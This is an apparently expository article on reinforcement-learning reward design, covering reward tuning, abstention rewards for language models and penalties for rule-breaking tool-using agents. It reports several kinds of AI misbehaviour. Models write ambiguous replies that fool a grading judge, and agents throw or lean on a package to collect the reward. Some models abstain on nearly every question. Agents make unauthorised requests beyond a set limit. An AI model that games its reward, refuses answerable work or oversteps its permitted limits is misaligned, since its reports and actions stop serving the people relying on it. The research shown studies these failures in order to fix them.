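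*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second chunks and avoids weighing crashes against progress within each one. If the car crashes or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the entire chunk scores −5, whatever progress the car made.

### Tuning by trial and error

Many published reward functions fail this simple arithmetic test, possibly because of how designers work. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had trained an agent, looked at the result, adjusted the reward and tried again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The paper also tests the effects of this practice.

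Their test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

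A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, reproduces the true score exactly. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 functions with Q-learning, trained ten agents on each, and added up the true score over all of training. They then repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate (how strongly each new experience changes the agent's estimates).

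The best reward functions under one setting were mostly not the best under another. Booth and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and at most 0.12 across their four comparisons. With only ten agents per function, chance must account for some of the disagreement, but not all of it. One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repeats, its average score was about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

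Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. One reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN, a deep version of Double Q-learning, and 107 with A2C, another common algorithm. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so luck had exaggerated the gap, but it was still large. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. It can spoil comparisons between algorithms, because the one designers used to tune the reward has an advantage.

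Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, design a reward function for the same task. Each had an hour, could choose the algorithm and its settings, and could win a small bonus for a high-scoring agent. On average, each participant tried 4.1 reward functions. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

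Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Most of these functions worked when the two were close together and failed when they were far apart. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in the easy placements, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues count a participant as overfitting if a function they had discarded earlier did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is fairly generous, since one algorithm is enough.

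The most common mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to rank the states from best to worst and give each a number to match. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant chose −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking itself looks sensible.

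A rough calculation shows why. At the water, the agent earns 0.3 on most steps, and it averages at least 0.17 even if it is thirsty on one step in ten. The food can be nine steps away. Suppose the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, earning 2.7 on the way. It eats for about ten steps, earning 10, then becomes thirsty and loses 9 on the walk back. That totals 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. The agent therefore collected the reward for being merely hungry instead of pursuing the goal, much as other agents collected progress bonuses by going in circles.

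One participant explained this danger aloud, but the reward function under their name still gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty.

The highway function in the audit looks like the same mistake. A crash, at −10, is the worst event on its list, and overtaking, at +0.5, is a modest bonus. The crash penalty looks small only when someone adds up the speed reward over a whole drive. This is only a likely explanation, because Booth and colleagues studied a single toy task and nobody recorded the highway designers' reasoning.

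### Starting from what people want

In August 2026, Shi and Knox set out a procedure meant to replace this kind of tuning in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. For example, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and driving safely matters because it avoids collisions. The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as trip duration in seconds.

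The designer next chooses which measurements to use as reward terms. To do this, the designer draws a graph of which measurements affect which others and assigns each measurement a cost. A measurement is covered if it is in the reward, or if everything that directly affects it is covered. Shi and Knox prove that a standard network-flow algorithm finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer cares about.

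Finally, people choose between pairs of invented trips, such as a slow, smooth one and a fast, jerky one. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the algorithm picks the next pair to rule out a large share of those left. With two terms, only the ratio of the weights matters, and each answer can halve the range of possible ratios, so seventeen answers can narrow it to less than a hundred-thousandth of its original width. This precision matters for crashes, whose weight may have to be thousands of times larger than the others.

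The number of questions is therefore manageable, but people may not answer them reliably, because fixing a weight that extreme means comparing a crash with something like an absurdly long delay. The indifference check would still be useful afterwards, because it applies to any reward function, regardless of where the weights came from.

The choice of terms also has weaknesses. Shi and Knox give peak acceleration or jerk as an example measurement for collisions, but penalising either would also penalise an emergency stop that prevents a crash. And if the algorithm replaces an outcome with its causes, the reward leaves out any cause missing from the graph. Shi and Knox's results are proofs and limits on the number of questions. They did not train agents or test the procedure with designers.

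Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a closely related method. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a few reward terms. The method then generates hypothetical pairs of outcomes, collects judgements of which is better, and fits the terms' weights to those judgements. In highway driving, insulin dosing and pandemic rules, the resulting functions agreed with the true reward more closely than functions that a language model wrote directly. Even giving that model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often didn't help.

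The preferences in these experiments came from the known true reward or from a language model, not from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured success by how similarly the two reward functions ranked 500 recorded runs. The Gran Turismo experiments showed that functions that agree on recordings can still train agents that drive differently.

### Revising the reward after watching the agent

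Another response is to automate the trial and error and give it better information. In 2023, a system called Eureka had a language model write reward code, train agents with it and revise it using numbers such as the success rate. Those numbers don't show whether a robot pushed a package to its destination or threw it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) added a model that watches videos of the trained agent.

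The RDA system uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write several reward functions. It trains an agent with each function, then reviews the videos and scores every subtask as a success, a partial success or a failure, with reasons. It keeps the best reward function, rewrites the subtask that caused the most trouble, and revises the code. Each run has five such rounds.

In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's agent threw the package. RDA's first agents leaned on it with their upper bodies, which moved it to the target but wasn't what the instruction meant. After watching these agents, RDA multiplied the reward for moving the package by the contact value of whichever hand had weaker contact, so that pushing earned nothing unless both hands were on the package. The score for following the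 instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over five rounds, although the agent was already completing the task by the second.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with human-written reward functions for the same benchmarks. The alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agent's behaviour follows the instruction.

| Reward written by | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
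|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 or 0.25 | 0.05 or 0.08 |

There were only four humanoid tasks, compared with 12 tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed instructions better than Eureka's but succeeded less often, perhaps because it is easier to get a package to the target by throwing it. The chart and the text give different figures for the human-written humanoid rewards.

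Most of the improvement came from watching the videos. On two test tasks, adding this step to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Producing more candidates also helped. Success rose from 0.20 with one reward function per round to 1.0 with eight. This fits the finding of Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, that the average automatically written reward fails and a designer needs many attempts to get a good one. Each attempt requires training another agent, so the method takes a lot of computation.

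The alignment scores may be unreliable, because GPT-4.1 assigned them and no person checked its judgments of the videos. RDA also trained every agent with the same learning algorithm, so its reward functions may be overfitted in the way that Booth and colleagues describe. A few short videos can show a robot leaning on a box, but they would almost certainly not show the crash of a car that crashes once every 2,000 km.

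## Language models that guess or say "I don't know"

The car in the previous section could drive or stay parked. Similarly, a language model asked a factual question can give an answer, which may be wrong, or write "I don't know", which researchers call abstaining. Models often give false answers that sound plausible and confident, which are called hallucinations. The rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

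Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and an abstention earns a. If the model's answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)L. That is more than a when:

p > (a + L)/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is a confidence threshold, the indifference point between answering and abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining (a) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer if confidence is above |
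|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |
| 0 | 9 | 90% |

When abstaining receives the same reward as a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know".

Different rewards can give the same threshold. Doubling the rewards 1, 0.5 and −1 and then subtracting 1 from each gives 1, 0 and −3, and both sets have a threshold of 75%. The subtraction doesn't change the threshold here because every question ends after one response.

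### Changing only the reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same models by the same method with two different rewards. Both gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two-way reward also gave −1 for "I don't know", while the three-way reward gave 0. By the formula, switching from the two-way to the three-way reward should raise the confidence threshold for answering from zero to 50%.

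The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages, some of them unhelpful. A larger model judged whether the answers were right. These are the results on CRAG's test questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta:

| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
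| Two-way | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The model trained with the three-way reward gave about half as many wrong answers as the model trained with the two-way reward, but its share of correct answers was 3.7 percentage points lower. Each model scores higher on the reward it was trained with. On the two-way reward, the two-way model averages 0.21 and the three-way model 0.13. On the three-way reward, they average 0.21 and 0.37, respectively.

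Accuracy fell much further in some settings. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 22.8% correctly after two-way training and only 8.4% after three-way training, again with retrieved documents. Wrong answers fell from 72.2% to 9.0%, and the model abstained on about 83% of the questions. The average score under the three-way reward therefore rose from −0.49 to −0.01. A user who wanted as many right answers as possible, and could check them, would prefer the model that guessed.

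### How the group comparison creates the threshold

Wei and colleagues used group-relative training (GRPO), which compares each response with the rest of its group. Their own example is a group of two responses, one an abstention and the other a wrong answer:

| Response | Two-way reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

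Under the two-way reward, the model learns nothing from this group. If a larger group contains a correct answer, the abstentions and the wrong answers both score below the group's average, so training discourages them. Training never encourages abstention in any group, and Wei and colleagues saw it drop quickly to almost zero.

With the three-way reward, an abstention scores above the group's average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. The threshold is again 50%, but it now applies to the share of attempts that succeeded instead of the model's confidence. For any other abstention reward a, training encourages abstention when that share is below (1 + a)/2, the formula's value for L = 1.

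The share is a rough estimate, though. A model that is right a quarter of the time will produce eight wrong answers in a row about one time in ten. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the size of *a* doesn't affect the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. One abstention among seven wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.65 whether *a* is 0.5 or −0.9.

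The choice of grader also affects how often a model abstains, because the model is rewarded for answers the grader accepts. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a rule-based check, Llama abstained on about 96% of the questions and got none right. The rule probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so abstaining would earn more on average than answering, even when the model could have answered correctly.

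### Sweeping the abstention reward

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. Together with the two versions above, these give four points on a scale:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

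They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. But that score is equivalent to the three-way reward, so it favours the model trained on that reward. If an abstention earns half a point instead, the model trained at 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which this kind of experiment can't determine.

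Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, ran a similar sweep on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" to the four options and trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
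|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

As the formula predicts, neither model abstained at −0.5. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining at that value is never better than guessing.

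When abstaining earned 0.3, the two models behaved very differently, and the weaker one, Granite, had more to gain from abstaining. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would earn it about −0.06 per question, far less than the 0.3 for abstaining every time. Qwen got 67.5% right, which would earn it 0.35 per question, and it raised its average to 0.50 by abstaining on some questions.

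The test set had only about 100 questions, so most of these percentages could be off by as much as ten points. Granite's jump from 7% to 78% is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 7.0% and 6.5% is too small to be meaningful.

On open-ended maths problems, Granite did not learn to abstain from reward alone. With an abstention reward of −0.25, its share of correct answers rose from 46% to 66%, but it never wrote "I don't know". The untrained model had abstained on only 0.03% of the problems, so the sampled groups contained almost no abstentions to reinforce, whereas the Pong agents had occasionally served by accident.

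Jha and colleagues therefore added a supervised step, training the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it had previously got wrong, before the reinforcement learning. After that, abstention rose steeply with the reward:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 2.5% | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| −0.75 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 58.6% | 12.4% |
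| −0.5 | 25% | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |

The threshold can't explain the bottom row. A model that abstains on 96% of the problems earns almost 0 on average. The earlier version of Granite, which never abstained and got 66% right, would have earned 0.32 under the same reward. Training had produced a policy far below the best one available, and the supervised step probably contributed, since the model also gave far fewer correct answers after it. Oddly, teaching the model to abstain on a random 30% of questions worked better than teaching it to abstain on the ones it had failed. At an abstention reward of −0.5, the version taught with random questions got 35% right and 26% wrong.

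### When abstaining crowds out answers

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied why models trained with fixed three-way rewards abstain too much. They sampled groups of eight responses from untrained models and excluded groups that provide no training signal about abstaining, such as those with only one kind of response. The most common type of remaining group contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, any abstention reward above the wrong-answer reward favours abstaining, so early training pushes the model towards abstaining before its answers can improve. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap", and it is a form of the inaction trap.

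In the most severe case, with 64 questions in each training batch, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

The proposed remedy, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on the group of eight responses. If at least one is correct, the model evidently has some chance of answering correctly, so abstaining gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining gets +1 and a wrong answer still gets −1.

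Suppose the other seven responses in the group are all attempts, each right with probability p. An abstention earns +1 only if all seven fail, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while an answer earns +1 with probability p. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when p > (1 − p)⁷, which puts the threshold at about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed three-way reward. If the other responses are mostly abstentions, fewer attempts can succeed and the threshold rises, reaching 50% when there is only one other attempt.

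The new reward alone therefore doesn't remove the trap, so KARL also splits training into two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining then earns no more than a wrong answer, so the model has a reason to keep trying. The other half use the group-dependent reward, so the model doesn't stop abstaining altogether. In the second stage, every question uses the group-dependent reward.

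Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and tested it on new questions from the same set:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Two-way reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Group-dependent reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
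| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

The group-dependent reward alone gives results close to those of the fixed three-way reward. Most of KARL's gain in correct answers came from the first stage, that is, from the order in which training applied the rewards.

The first stage also needs its mixture of rewards. When it rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. After training on easy questions, which the untrained model got right about 90% of the time, the model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

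By the same calculation, group size should also matter. With groups of four, the threshold should be about 32%, and abstention did rise, from 40.6% to 56.8%. With groups of sixteen, the threshold should fall to about 13%, but abstention stayed about the same, at 42.2%, so the calculation captures only part of what happens in training.

KARL also had an advantage on other tests. On biomedical questions, the Llama model trained with KARL got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong, while the one trained with the fixed three-way reward got 39.0% right and 4.0% wrong. Across two models and four test sets, KARL scored higher on correct minus wrong answers in seven of eight comparisons. The fixed three-way reward is this same score, so the models trained directly on it usually failed to find a policy that would have earned more reward.

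How much the three-way reward lowers accuracy seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training. On Natural Questions without retrieved documents, Llama's accuracy was 3.6 points lower with the three-way reward than with the two-way one in Wei and colleagues' experiment, and 21.4 points lower in Gao and colleagues'. Both experiments used the same base model and the same three-way reward. Their two-way rewards gave different scores to anything but a correct answer, −1 in the first experiment and 0 in the second, but the group comparison cancels out this difference. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and let the model reason before answering, while Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and allowed at most 64 tokens with no reasoning. Nobody has tested which of these differences in training explains the gap in results.

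Gao and colleagues also found a case of reward hacking. When a single judge model sorted responses into correct, wrong and uncertain, the trained model learned to write ambiguous replies. The judge could classify such a reply as correct if it contained the right answer and as uncertain if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty either way. The researchers fixed this by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining responses to the judge.

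### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models measure the share of questions answered correctly. A wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is a main reason hallucinations persist. They compare the models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, who do best by filling in every blank.

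The proof is short. If a question has a correct answer, at least one possible response has some chance of being correct, so its expected score is above 0. Abstaining always scores 0, so it is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its instructions suggest that an abstention could score lower than a helpful-looking answer with factual errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models, data and training methods, so the scores can affect behaviour even when they are not the training reward. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate hallucination test won't help much if all the main tests still favour guessing.

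Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.09 for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

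They propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question, such as 75% of the credit for abstaining and none for a wrong answer. The same model can then guess where guessing is harmless and abstain where it isn't. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower score in the table therefore came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge.

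Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule affects the case for adopting a fix. The fix had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5 it lowered ordinary accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same change raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. With open rubrics, the fix helped all four models tested, at every penalty. (Where the rubric had no penalty, a variant picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

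The models were told the rule and its penalties but were still too confident to follow it well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the fix, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Scoring rules are only part of the cause of hallucination. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and Kalai and colleagues prove that this alone produces errors about arbitrary facts. Under their simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, which is why hallucinations are not inevitable, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, Vempala proposes scores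 of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for uncertainty and a negative number for an error, the same form as TruthRL's three-way reward.

The link from benchmarks to behaviour is the least tested part of the argument. TruthRL shows that models almost stop abstaining when the training reward treats abstentions as errors. No comparable experiment shows how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from developers' attention to leaderboards.

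The mathematician Wei Xing published a reply soon after the 2025 paper, which Live Science reprinted as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing accepts the proof but doubts that companies will act on it, because users want confident answers to every question and checking confidence takes extra computation. Xing argues that the business incentives "remain fundamentally misaligned with reducing hallucinations".

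The objection about cost applies to the fix that Kalai and colleagues tested, which needs two answers and a comparison for every question. It applies less to TruthRL, where the extra work happens during training and the finished model answers only once. The objection about users is harder to dismiss. TruthRL's Llama model declined to answer about a quarter of CRAG's questions even with web pages available, and a company that loses customers with each "I don't know" is in effect setting *a*, the reward for abstaining, below zero.

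## Penalties for forbidden steps in tool-using agents

When a model answers a single question, a designer can judge it by the answer alone. An agent that searches files, runs commands or makes phone calls takes many steps before it produces a result, and some of those steps may be forbidden. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that answers a question about a program's code. One run searches the code, opens the right file and answers from what it finds, while the other gives the same answer from memory without opening anything. A reward for correct answers is the same for both runs, although answering from memory fails whenever the code differs from what the model remembers.

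In July 2026, researchers at the University of Washington and Pine AI, a company whose assistant makes phone calls for its users, proposed RLVP, a method for training agents to follow rules that don't affect whether a task counts as successful. The researchers call these rules outcome-neutral. For example, a phone agent should not keep calling someone who doesn't pick up, should call only during business hours, and should complete any required identity check. Training on the result alone doesn't reward an agent for following these rules, and it may encourage the agent to break them if skipping a check saves time.

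RLVP keeps the reward for the result and adds penalties for forbidden steps. Its developers argue that a program can often recognise a bad step with certainty, but can rarely tell whether a step has brought the agent closer to its goal.

### From a broken rule to a training signal

RLVP adds five things to group-relative training:

1. A rule engine, which is an ordinary program, checks each action against written rules. In file-handling tasks, it looks for actions such as overwriting a file the agent has never read, or submitting a change without testing it.
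2. An action that breaks a rule gets a penalty, −λ, and an action that fulfils an obligation gets a credit, +β. Both apply to the tokens of that action and not to the whole attempt.
3. The method normalises these path terms separately from the outcome rewards, so that the scale of one doesn't distort the other.
4. A few scripted demonstrations show the agent compliant behaviour at the start.
5. Once the agent complies reliably, the designer can fade the path terms out and leave only the outcome reward.

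On a file task with four stages, adding the path terms to the attempt's total reward instead of attaching them to particular actions doubled the number of episodes the agent needed to reach the target success rate. Fading the terms also helped on that task, because agents that kept receiving them added unnecessary compliance steps to their episodes. Fading made no clear difference in theorem proving.

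Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *C3* why the location of a penalty can matter. They trained a search agent and flagged its malformed tool calls and repeated searches. When the reward depended only on the result, 29% of the tokens in the flagged passages had positive advantages, so training was reinforcing them. C3 reverses the sign of those advantages and leaves all others unchanged.

This raised average accuracy on seven question sets from 47.8% to 50.2% under PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to estimate advantages. About two-thirds of the gain came from one set, on which ordinary PPO had scored well below the model trained only on examples. Using the same flags as extra rewards did not consistently help. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a similar setup for a scientific agent, in which one check tests whether the task is solved and another penalises the message that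 contains an error.

### Four failed attempts at one task

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix a program and all of them fail. Two rules apply: read a file before overwriting it, and run the tests before submitting. Let each rule kept earn 1 and each rule broken lose 1. For simplicity, the table gives each attempt a single path score:

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Outcome advantage | Path score | Path advantage |
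|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file, tests, submits | 0 | 0 | +2 | +1.52 |
| Reads the file, submits untested | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Overwrites an unread file, never submits | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.51 |
| Overwrites an unread file, submits untested | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1.18 |

When all four attempts fail, every outcome reward equals the group's average, so the agent learns nothing from the outcome. The path scores differ, and training on them favours the careful attempt even though it failed. The same would be true if all four attempts had succeeded. RLVP's developers call this the variance account, in which an added reward term helps a group-relative learner only if it varies between attempts that have the same outcome.

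Groups with no variation in reward are common in hard tasks. On the four-stage file task, which the untrained model completed about 8% of the time, 65% of training steps under the outcome reward produced no learning signal. DAPO, a variant of group-relative training that replaces such groups with new samples, reduced this to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many episodes as it used. With the path terms, 8% of training steps produced no learning signal.

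Rewarding progress could also supply the missing variation in reward, but only if some attempts make progress. For software bugs, a natural measure of progress is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passes. In 156 attempts at real bugs, a model with 30 billion parameters never passed a hidden test, so this reward would have been 0 every time. Rule violations are much easier to find than progress in the attempts of a model that is still weak at the task.

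Path terms changed the behaviour of a smaller model trained on similar bugs, but it still fixed almost none of them. Under the outcome reward, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the path terms, which directly rewarded testing and editing and penalised the bad habits, the figure rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, and the agent re-ran failed commands less often. This is evidence that the agent learned the behaviours they rewarded, but not that it became better at repairing software.

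### Fewer violations, with little success to lose

On the tasks that RLVP's developers constructed, agents trained with the method succeeded often and broke almost no rules. Agents trained only on the outcome broke rules in nearly every episode. The developers also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks:

| Measure | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
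| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 13 | About 4 |
| Task success rate | 0.097 | 0.122 |

The RLVP agent broke a rule about once for every 20 productive actions, while the other agent broke nearly one rule per productive action. The RLVP agent therefore did not avoid violations by doing less.

The evidence that this does not reduce task success is much weaker. The agent completes only about one task in ten, so its success rate could not fall much. That rate was also a fifth lower than the other agent's, although a gap of 2.5 percentage points may be due to chance. The developers treat the two rates as equal and acknowledge that they need to test a more capable model. They have not yet tested the method on live phone calls either.

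Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, provides a better test of the cost, because the agents there could do the work. In one task, an agent completes jobs using its own computer and an outside service, and its instructions limit the number of requests to the service. The task reward measures the work done. The penalised version subtracts 1 at the end if the agent has broken a rule at any point. Each figure comes from 48 attempts by a model with 4 billion parameters:

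| Training | Attempts with a violation | Completed without a violation | Work done under the limit | Work done with a higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 72.9% | 0.675 | 0.834 |
| Task reward only | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.908 | 0.999 |
| Task reward and penalty | 8.3% | 91.7% | 0.689 | 0.965 |

Under the lower limit, the penalty removed most of the extra work that the task reward had produced, because much of that work relied on unauthorised requests. When the limit was higher, the penalised agent used the additional requests and did nearly as much work as the unpenalised one, so it had learned to respect the limit rather than simply avoid the service.

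Breaking these rules earns more task reward, so they are not outcome-neutral. The penalty therefore has to exceed the difference between the best reward available with a violation and the best available without one. In one pair of cases, raising the limit let the penalised agent increase its requests from 9 to 17 and its work from 0.708 to 1.000. Making those extra requests without permission would have gained it about 0.29, so a penalty of 1 was more than enough. If a rule is outcome-neutral, the difference is zero and any positive penalty makes compliance the better choice.

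The habit also carried over to other rules. On 32 new tasks in which the requirements for evidence changed partway through, the penalised agent finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on task reward alone. But when Shen added the penalty after an agent had learned to break the rules, further training removed only some of the violations.

### Why a penalty needs an outcome reward

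RLVP's developers give four rules for designing penalties:

- Penalise a specific action that a program can check and that doesn't decide the outcome, and never penalise a failure to act.
- Keep the outcome reward alongside the penalty.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
- Make sure that the agent can reach the compliant behaviour and cannot fake it.

The outcome reward is kept to avoid the inaction trap. An agent that can receive only penalties does best by doing nothing, like the Pong agents that did not serve.

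As with crash penalties for self-driving cars, adding a reward for success makes acting worthwhile only if the agent is good enough. Suppose success earns 1 and each broken rule subtracts λ. An attempt that succeeds with probability p and breaks m rules on average then has an expected return of p − λm. A beginner that succeeds 8% of the time and breaks two rules per attempt should act only if λ is below 0.04.

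RLVP's developers tested the trap by training a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language. They compared five reward signals, with three runs each. When the only signal was a penalty for each failed proof command, success fell to about zero in all three runs. When they added a reward for progress, one run reached complete success and the other two collapsed. The other three signals had no penalty, and none of their runs collapsed, even when the signal rewarded any valid command.

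In the sweep, the penalty for failed commands did not work alone, but none of the five signals combined it with only an outcome reward. Failed commands are also a normal part of searching for a proof, so penalising them discourages useful attempts. Shen's experiment partly covers the untested combination, since it used a penalty with an outcome reward and no credits, and it did not produce inaction.

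Badly chosen rules can still make an agent avoid risky actions altogether, even when the task has a working outcome reward. On an airline customer-service test, this happened with general rules, such as confirming before making a change. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, avoided the problem. But they performed no better than the outcome reward alone, because no rule could specify which of the permitted changes a customer wanted.

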